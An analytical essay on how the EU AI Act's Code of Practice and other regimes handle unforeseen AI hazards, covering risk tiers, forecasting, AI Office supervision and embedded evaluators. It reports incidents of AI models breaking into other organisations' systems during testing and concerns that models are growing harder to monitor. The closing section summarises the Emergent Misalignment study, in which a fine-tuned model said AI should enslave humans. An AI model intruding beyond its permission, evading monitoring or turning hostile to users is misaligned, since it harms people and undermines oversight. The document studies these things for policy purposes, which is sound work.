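### How the later steps deal with surprises

Risks from both branches then go through the same analysis. The developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is.

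The tests must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The model clause above has a similar requirement, but it applies to the model as a whole. In the Code, open-ended testing is part of analysing a risk the developer has already identified, and is meant to improve understanding of that risk. A team testing for cyber offence might still find something unrelated, and the developer would then have to consider it, because the open search covers any relevant information the developer has about the model. But the Code doesn't clearly require developers to look beyond the identified risks.

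The Code is more specific about how thorough testing should be. It lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and must draw out at least as much of its capability as a relevant attacker could. A developer's lawyer and an official could easily agree in advance on what the 20-day period requires.

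The developer must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. Earlier in development, it runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute or a new group of users. A trigger on the day the developer's own staff start using the model would cover internal use like that of Mythos, but the Code doesn't require any particular trigger.

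To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document written for both the EU and California, has three tiers for cyber offence. In the lowest tier, the model gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. In the middle tier, it removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the highest tier, it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

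METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests a cyber tier that is easier to check. A model reaches this tier when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Both kinds of tier make developers plan for stronger versions of hazards they already know, but a new kind of hazard has no tiers yet.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate and the model scores 38%. If outsiders testing the developer's earlier models got scores 1.4 times as high as the developer did, the new model's true success rate may be about 53%, and the developer should treat the tier as reached. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

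In its report to the AI Office, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and names the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if there is a serious incident with a similar model, or if developments suggest for some other reason that the assessment is materially inaccurate. The last trigger is the most useful for unexpected developments, because it applies even if nobody predicted the reason.

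After release, the developer watches how people use the model, through methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and public forums. It normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators may well try something the developer's own testers never considered.

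### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within six months and a 50% chance within a year. The safeguards for that tier take six months to build. If the developer wants no more than a 20% chance of being unprepared, it has to start building them now, even though there is a 50% chance that the tier is more than a year away.

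The Code allows developers to use joint forecasts. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office, talked about pooling forecasts. An average of several forecasts is usually better than a single one, but it helps less if the forecasters make the same mistakes. If five developers are each typically wrong by six months and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by 2.7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it will typically be wrong by 4.9 months. The correlation could easily be that high, because developers read the same research and extend the same trends.

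An official could also use a pool of forecasts to compare developers. If four developers expect models to reach a tier within a year and the fifth expects it to take three, the fifth should have to explain why. But the outlying forecast may be the most valuable, since that developer may have seen an early result. A pool should therefore show all the forecasts as well as the average.

The outcome of the discussion is unclear. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting on monitoring after release, competition from unsafe models, and copyright, but mentions no decision by the AI Office on forecasts. The Code leaves the method to each developer.

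Developers may also never have to forecast a hazard they found through the open search. The duty to forecast applies only to risks with tiers, and developers can use other criteria for a risk outside the four specified ones if tiers don't suit it.

### A model that identifies anonymous authors

Suppose a developer is testing a new model that reasons much better than its predecessor. While reading transcripts from the manipulation tests, a tester notices that the model has identified the author of an anonymous forum post from the writing style alone. Nobody trained it to do this. The tester then gives it a set of anonymous texts, each with samples of public writing by 1,000 possible authors. It picks the right author 60% of the time, compared with 4% for the old model.

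If each text costs €2 to process, an employer or a government with 10,000 anonymous complaints could identify about 6,000 of the writers for €20,000, provided that everyone who wrote one is among the candidates. Whistleblowers and victims of abuse would have good reason to stop writing.

None of the four named risks fits. The model doesn't help with a weapon or break into a computer, and it does what its user asks. An employer might use the names to intimidate critics, but the model hasn't persuaded or deceived anyone, so it would be hard to call this manipulation. If the Code had only a list, the developer could stop looking for risks here.

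In the open search, the discovery should go on the first list, because the five types of risk include risks to fundamental rights, and privacy is one of the examples. It could still be dropped at several later points, or never reach the list.

| Point | Why the risk could drop out | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The tester skips the odd transcript | Another tester or an outsider may notice |
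| First list | The developer sees it as a curiosity | Privacy is one of the Code's own examples |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Older software can also compare writing styles | The previous model was right only 4% of the time |
| Significant impact on the EU market | The harm is to people's rights and is hard to price | Services that rely on anonymity would lose users |
| Spread across the value chain | No product uses the ability yet | Every business that builds on the model gets it |
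| Acceptance | Competitors' models can do the same | More people would still gain access |

If the tester misses the transcript, an official might still find one like it. The developer's report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the model names an author in 1% of transcripts, five samples have a 5% chance of including a case, but 200 samples from 40 tests have an 87% chance. The official would have to read them all and understand why the case matters. The report isn't due until the day of release, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so the public would probably have the model by then.

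The condition about high-impact capabilities is the most likely to exclude the risk. It also gets harder to meet over time, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Once many ordinary models can identify authors, the ability is no longer specific to the most advanced ones, so the risk can stop counting as "systemic" even as it gets worse because far more people can use the ability.

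Developers can still dismiss a risk at the last step by pointing to competitors' models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That is often true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others' models. At the July meeting, according to CADE, the AI Office insisted that developers use clauses about competitors' unsafe models only in exceptional circumstances.

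The four named risks skip the first five decision points, but any other risk reaches the analysis only if the developer makes the right decision at all five. If a careful developer has a 90% chance of doing so at each point, and the decisions are independent, the risk reaches the analysis 59% of the time. With a 70% chance at each point, that falls to 17%. Real decisions aren't independent, since a developer that takes the hazard seriously at the start will probably continue to do so.

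If the risk passes the identification step, the Code's later steps suit it fairly well. The developer could set one risk tier at identifying half of the authors from 1,000 candidates, which the model has passed, and another at identifying half from a million. It could train the model to refuse such requests. The developer's report could warn that the risk would become unacceptable if the model could search the web for candidates by itself.

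Outside evaluators would be harder to find for a new hazard, because they need significant expertise in the risk and few people have it. The Code lets a developer go ahead without them after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, as long as the developer accounts for the extra uncertainty.

### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has usually been through the full process. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model, and the new model must score no higher on quick tests of its general abilities and of abilities related to the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

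If a risk meets these conditions, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If all the identified risks meet them, it can also skip the updates it would otherwise send every six months for its most capable models.

The exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of a well-tested model. But suppose the large model in the example can't identify authors, and a smaller version learns to when it is trained further on forum posts to make its conversation more natural. The smaller model scores lower on every general test, and nobody has a test for identifying authors. The smaller model could then qualify as similarly safe for all four named risks, and the outsiders who might have found the ability would lose their free access.

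The developer still has to carry out the open search before it can claim the exemption. Because it knows about the extra training, it might think to ask what else a model learns from millions of forum posts, but if it is in a hurry, it could say that no material increase in risk was foreseeable.

Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as references if the developer knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. These models need not have gone through the Code's process, so an unnoticed hazard in one of them becomes part of the standard for later models. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped. Three new versions could appear in that time at the pace of OpenAI's recent releases.

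### Has any signatory found a fifth risk?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic name no systemic risk clearly outside the Code's four in their public frameworks. OpenAI uses the Code's categories. Google DeepMind lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber risks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment, which largely overlaps with the Code's loss of control. Google DeepMind also says it continues to look for other areas of risk. Anthropic's December 2025 framework also covers the four and groups sabotage by AI with loss of control.

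OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold for deaths and property damage. The definition doesn't exclude other severe harms, but a hazard like identifying anonymous authors would look out of place beside that threshold.

OpenAI's document also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets developers replace tiers only for risks outside the four it specifies. The document doesn't forecast when a model will reach the next tier, either. However, it is only the public summary, and the AI Office should have a fuller version.

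Developers' earlier frameworks included different processes for finding unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy specified no way to identify new kinds of risk before release, although its adversarial testing and bug bounties could help. xAI had no explicit process either. Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, had the clearest process. It held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and designed new assessments if they found any.

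Outsiders can't tell whether the signatories searched properly and found nothing that meets the three conditions, or barely searched. Developers have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full reports go to the AI Office and must describe the open search, so one of them could contain a fifth risk that the public doesn't know about. METR's template would have developers publish their reasons for including or excluding each risk they considered. This would take them little work, and readers could see whether a developer had considered a hazard and why it had dismissed it.

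### Is the open search too vague or too weak?

Developers can fairly object that the open search is too vague. Almost any harm could be a risk to "society as a whole", and an overly broad definition may burden developers whose models pose little risk. Vagueness is also a problem for the regulator. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, has to work with definitions that partly depend on the developers' own criteria.

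This problem remains even when the Code names a risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results difficult to compare. The open search has no agreed hazard to test for, so it is bound to give officials even less to compare.

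But the AI Office can point developers to specific risks without amending the Code. Developers must take relevant information from the Office into account, so it could publish a brief notice warning that models have begun to identify anonymous authors. Every signatory would then have to consider that risk in its next assessment, though it could still decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code in detail. It explains who within a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a checklist. A similar report on Measure 2.1 could explain what evidence shows that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition most likely to exclude the invented hazard.

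Other critics could say that the open search is too weak, because the developer writes the first list, applies the conditions and decides what is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, similarly criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The review also calls one of the framework's thresholds, for models that might undermine human control, "notably vague".

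AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the Code on the grounds that it makes companies consider more risks than before. When the article appeared, no company's framework fully covered all four risks the Code names. Anthropic's policy didn't address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

Developers have since changed their published categories. Anthropic's framework of December 2025 includes manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025, but its framework for the EU covers harmful manipulation. California's law doesn't name manipulation, so the Code probably explains both changes. This is good evidence that naming a risk gets developers to write about it. The open search has had no visible effect on their published categories.

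The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has proposed identifying systemic risks with a combination of capability triggers and safety benchmarks. This could help identify risks from a model whose abilities look ordinary but whose behaviour is worrying, though the benchmarks are still in development.

The AI Office could do more by announcing that it expects some open-ended testing for risks the developer has not identified. The Code is meant to be interpreted by its purpose so that it keeps up with AI development, which gives the Office a reasonable basis for expecting this. The Office could start by asking for a fixed share of the testing time, such as four of the 20 business days, and for transcripts of what the testers tried.

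## Supervising the judgement that a principle leaves to firms

Suppose the AI Office receives those transcripts and thinks the developer was wrong to call a risk unforeseeable. The developer built the model, chose the tests and wrote the assessment, so it knows far more than the official who has to contradict it. The official needs information from inside the company, colleagues who can interpret it, and the power to make the developer act before anyone is harmed. The Office should also publish its reasons, so that other developers know how it interprets "foreseeable".

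### When officials should have this much discretion

An official with these powers can delay a product or cost a company millions on the basis of a judgement. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, published by GovAI, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that supervision is justified for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

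The first condition is easiest to accept for hazards that nobody has described, since a list doesn't include them and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The argument for it is weaker for familiar hazards, where an inspector can check a fixed testing period with little discretion.

Whether supervision could work depends on the agency. In 2007 the SEC had seven staff to supervise five investment banks, so it would have failed this condition even if the general case for supervising banks was strong. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, so there is some evidence on how well it meets the condition.

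### What the AI Office can find out

Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed the Office to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

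Employees can contact the Office through a confidential whistleblower tool, much as the chairs of the Code recommended in 2025. For unexpected hazards, this may be as useful as the power to demand documents, because an engineer who has seen something strange can report it even if officials don't suspect that there is a document to ask for.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests suggested that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

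In October, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. Without its legal powers, the Office would have had to accept what the companies chose to send.

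The Commission later asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions:

- How many incidents were there, and where did they affect the EU?
- How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since?
- What do they know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor?

The last question is the most promising for unexpected hazards, because it concerns a technical trend that could cause trouble in many different ways.

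Critics have complained that Brussels learned of a major incident from a company's blog post, but a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Even if so, the regulator knew only what the companies had noticed and decided to report. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had OpenAI's report on another incident, from May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

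In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, including compute figures and test results. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

An official who wants to dispute what was foreseeable mostly needs documents from before the event, including plans for tests that the developer dropped and any messages from worried engineers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points to decisions that can easily go unrecorded, such as what the developer means by "safe" and when it stops testing, and proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. Developers would have to disclose what they decided, but the taxonomy wouldn't require any particular decision. If one developer stops testing after ten days without a finding and another after thirty, an official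 could at least ask the first why it stopped sooner.

The Office can also compare confidential reports from several developers. If three have found a dangerous ability, the Office has good reason to doubt a fourth that calls the ability unforeseeable, though it can't fairly expect the fourth to have known what its competitors reported in confidence. The Office could warn every developer about the ability, without saying who found it, so that it could fairly expect them to know about it in later cases.

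A different team may hold some of the information. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by a researcher at the think tank interface, who recommends that the AI Office and the officials enforcing the Digital Services Act connect their risk assessments. Those officials may be the first to see how a new ability affects users, while the AI Office has the test results that could explain the effects.

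### About forty people

The chairs of the Code recommended that the AI safety unit grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports Commission figures from before August 2026, which show more than 140 staff in the Office, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36.

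Fortune reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. If all of them joined the existing safety unit, it would have nearly 80 staff. But the New York Times still counted about 40 in late September, so the new staff may not have arrived or may work elsewhere in the Office. Either way, the unit was well short of 100 staff.

Checking every model would take almost all of the unit's 40 staff. As a rough estimate, suppose ten developers each release six models a year. For each model, two officials spend 20 working days on the report, and five more spend 20 days repeating the most important tests. That comes to 8,400 working days a year, or about 38 full-time staff, which would leave about two people to investigate incidents, write guidance and interview whistleblowers. The Office will have to skip many of the tests, and it needs a way of choosing which ones to repeat that doesn't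 always favour familiar hazards.

More staff would help only if they had the right skills. The chairs urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches researchers directly, pays them much more than is usual in government and hires quickly. The institute has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

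The chairs also worried that it was nobody's job at the Office to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for enforcement. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit, because the existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

The Office has done some of this since. In November, it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to an advisory body. According to the European Commission, the Office's panel of outside scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, models that are hard to monitor and self-improving AI. These meetings may catch a trend early, but panel members have other jobs, and meetings are a poor substitute for having someone read test transcripts every day.

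### Stopping a model before it does harm

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly turnover, but a fine usually comes after the harm. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, and it can require safeguards, but only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

That condition protects developers from action based on an official's hunch, but it is hard to meet for a new hazard. In the invented case of a model that identifies anonymous authors, officials would first have to build a test and get enough results to substantiate their concern. Until then, they could ask the developer questions and hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A supervisor would be better placed with a power between dialogue and withdrawing a model, such as ordering two more weeks of testing when an assessment has an obvious gap.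 Ordering unnecessary tests would do far less harm than wrongly withdrawing a model.

The research exemption makes early action even harder. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this puts the 2026 incidents outside the Office's authority. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the case who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

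The Code supports the second reading to some extent, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Office has the least power during testing, when a developer is most likely to discover an unexpected ability.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open in December, they will come five months after the July break-in.

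### Evaluators with a desk at the company

US banking regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they can read internal documents and talk to staff without waiting for a quarterly report. Two AI developers now have a similar arrangement, although no law requires it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all outside organisations that study AI models.

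| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Anthropic's decision | Agreements with OpenAI | The AI Act |
| Extent of access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Documents, interviews and models, on request |
| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can respond to preliminary findings and claim confidentiality |
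| Power to order changes or impose fines | No | No | Yes |

METR's staff may notice things that an official in Brussels never would, such as an odd result that engineers discuss but leave out of the report. But if METR's staff conclude that a model is too dangerous to use, they can only say so. A company that disagrees can use the model anyway, and it can legally end the arrangement next year. The developers most likely to invite evaluators in are probably not the ones that most need watching.

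Delaying a report could also matter more than redacting it. If a report on a dangerous ability comes out a month late, other developers may release models with the same ability in the meantime. A company's request to delay publication for security reasons shouldn't stop evaluators from telling the regulator about the ability at once.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. The teams would have both daily access and legal powers, but placing five people at each of ten developers would require 50 staff, more than the current safety unit has.

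Officials who work inside a company may also start to see things its way. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised banks and found its examiners too deferential to them. Rotating examiners regularly reduces this danger, but each new examiner needs months to learn how the company works.

### Britain's financial regulator relies on the duties it has

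The FCA regulates AI in finance through existing principles and has said that it doesn't plan special rules for AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty and on a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their part of the business. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers about a loan, the bank has to answer for foreseeable harm just as it would if an employee had misled them.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" attitude that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee accepted that existing rules covered AI, but wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer protection rules applied and what it expected of senior managers.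 It also recommended stress tests for shocks caused by AI.

The committee mostly complained about a lack of certainty. A manager who is personally accountable for a model that nobody fully understands will want to know how much checking is enough. Without an answer, some managers may refuse to use the model, and others may approve it without knowing whether they have checked it enough.

The FCA had also commissioned the Mills Review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, which came out in July 2026. In October, the FCA published examples of good practice. Examples are quick to produce and replace, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But they describe what a good firm did, so a firm that did somewhat less still can't tell whether it broke the rules.

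The FCA's approach also has a gap for emergent capabilities. It mainly supervises firms that use AI models, and a bank can't see how a model was trained or run the tests its developer could. If the model has an ability that its developer missed, a prudent bank would probably miss it too, so any resulting harm wouldn't be foreseeable to the bank. The FCA therefore depends on somebody else to supervise the developer.

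### What discretion costs

Developers first have to work out what officials want. Two days before enforcement began, Commission officials said AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A developer's lawyer would have to decide whether this was a legal requirement, a hint about future enforcement or just a sensible remark to journalists.

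Companies react to this uncertainty differently. Suppose officials would accept 20 days of open-ended testing but haven't said so. A cautious developer tests for 30 days and a bold one for 10. If each day has a 5% chance of revealing a hidden hazard, they find it with the following probabilities:

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the hazard |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 79% |

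The two developers test for 40 days in total and find the hazard 59% of the time on average. If each had tested for 20 days, they would have found it 64% of the time. Developers find the most in the first days of testing, so the cautious developer's extra days don't make up for the ones the bold developer skips.

A bold developer may also decide that risking a fine is cheaper than doing more testing. Suppose it has yearly sales of €10 billion, which makes its maximum fine under the AI Act €300 million, and more testing would cost it €100 million in lost sales. If it sees a 20% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is €60 million, less than the cost of testing. At 50%, the expected fine is €150 million, and testing is cheaper. The developer's estimate of that chance will depend partly on whether the Office has enough staff to notice the missing testing.

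Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and may now face formal investigations, while a developer that kept quiet about a similar incident, or never noticed it, faces no questions. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Office could make that reassurance more convincing by promising lower penalties to companies that report quickly and much higher ones to companies that conceal an incident.

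Politicians can influence enforcement without changing the law. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation. The Commission hadn't decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, applied pressure in the other direction, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. An official deciding whether a risk was foreseeable will know about both pressures, and a word as vague as "foreseeable" leaves room to give in to either. The FSA had felt similar pressure to be less intrusive before 2008.

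Capture happens more slowly, as a regulator comes to share the interests or outlook of the companies it supervises. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that large technology companies had weakened the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that they found nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers were US companies, while about 350 other organisations had more restricted access. Google had complained that the other participants heavily outweighed developers.

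Most leading developers are American, and drafters had to ask them which tests were feasible, so the invitation figures don't prove regulatory capture. The greater danger may be that officials get most of their ideas about which risks are foreseeable from companies that benefit when few risks count as foreseeable. Outside scientists, whistleblowers and victims of incidents can provide other ideas.

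### Unfair or deceptive AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces one of the broadest principles in American law, a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress did not have to mention AI for the ban to cover it.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios reported that Anthropic had warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how its models are designed. A principle can therefore affect a company's behaviour before anyone has ruled on what it means.

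One half of the standard covers deceptive practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A developer takes a clear risk if it promises thorough testing and doesn't do it, but less risk if it promises nothing. Used alone, this test would encourage developers to publish less about their safety work, while other laws call for them to publish more.

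Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This could cover a harm that no developer had described, if the FTC can show that the injury has happened or is likely. But the test concerns consumers, so it doesn't easily cover a model that helps someone attack a power station.

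The unfairness test was once much vaguer. The FTC explained how it would interpret "unfair" in a 1980 policy statement, after Congress had objected to its broad use of the power, and Congress wrote a similar definition into law in 1994. Some of the details came from cases. After hackers repeatedly broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers, the company argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, noting that the FTC had already published a guide for businesses and complaints against other companies with weak security.

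But in 2018, another appeals court threw out the FTC's order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order didn't tell the company what to do or stop doing. An AI regulator could lose in the same way if it orders a developer to test "adequately" without explaining what was missing.

### Making the next case easier to predict

Regulators can make discretion easier to manage by publishing guidance. The European Commission's report on who manages risk inside a company divides a short duty in the Code into four responsibilities, which are oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It bases this interpretation on the duty's wording, legal context and purpose. A compliance officer will probably treat the report's checklist as a rule, even though the Code's wording hasn't changed.

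A checklist is useful for a question such as who should be in charge. With unexpected hazards, it could bring back the problems of a closed list, because a developer may stop looking once it has ticked every box. Officials should state in the guidance that the principle still applies to anything the guidance leaves out, and should set an expiry date. If guidance on testing lapsed after a year, officials would have to compare it with that year's incidents before renewing it.

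A safe harbour goes further by promising firms that they won't be in breach if they take certain steps. The Code offers a weak version. Verdict, a business publication, quotes the Commission as promising signatories a "reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty". But under the Code's terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Formal European standards, once they exist, will give developers a stronger legal presumption that they comply.

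A full safe harbour would be risky for a hazard that nobody has described, since a developer could follow every step and still ignore a warning from its own engineers. Legislators could limit the protection to named hazards and withdraw it if the developer knew, or had been told, about another hazard. For unnamed hazards, they could exempt a developer from fines for a hazard that testing missed, provided it had completed the agreed days of testing with qualified outsiders and reported all the findings. The developer would still have to deal with the hazard as soon as it appeared.

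Published decisions can settle questions that guidance writers did not foresee. A useful decision would describe what the developer knew, which tests it ran, why officials found them inadequate and what would have been enough. The Office should also publish some cases in which it accepted a developer's reasons, because companies that see only the fines can't tell how far above the minimum they are. Officials may have to leave out technical details that would help an attacker, but they can usually explain their reasoning without them.

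As of early December 2026, the Office has published no decision on what a developer should have foreseen. Once it decides that a hazard the first developer could not have foreseen now counts as a known risk, later developers will have something close to a rule. The Office could publish its finding that the risk is now known as soon as it is confident about the hazard, and decide later whether the first developer was at fault.

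## Testing the definitions against hazards that appeared in 2025 and 2026

Until the AI Office or a court publishes such a decision, anyone can test the definitions on hazards that have already appeared. Five from 2025 and 2026 are useful because each surprised at least some of the people responsible for watching for such hazards. The three definitions are the EU Code's open search for risks, the Code's four named risks and the list in California's SB 53. A developer that signs the Code must apply the first two together, but testing them separately shows what each one adds.

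It also matters whether researchers, journalists or the developers themselves had published warnings before each hazard appeared. An earlier warning makes it harder for a developer to call the harm unforeseeable, and helps to show whether the surprise was when the hazard appeared, how it came about, or what kind of hazard it was.

### A model that changed character after learning to write bad code

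In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for code and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. The examples contain nothing about politics, ethics or the role of AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

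Models trained on secure code behaved normally. Models trained on the same insecure code also gave normal answers in nearly all cases when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The flaws in the code therefore didn't cause the change on their own. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

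The closest earlier warning came from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in October 2023. They removed most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the safeguards a little. A developer that read this in 2024 would have expected a fine-tuned model to obey bad requests more often, but would hardly have expected it to be hostile towards users who had asked for nothing harmful. Betley's team found this effect by accident. Before publication, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

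Of the five hazards, this one comes nearest to a surprise of kind.

The Code's closest category is loss of control, because the Code mentions misalignment with human intent as a possible source of that risk. But a model that produces nasty replies in a chat window is still easy to switch off, so a developer could argue that nobody had lost control of it. In the open search, misalignment would count as a source of risk, but the developer would still have to name a large-scale harm that might come from it. SB 53 applies only if the changed model could cause mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage by one of the paths the law lists.

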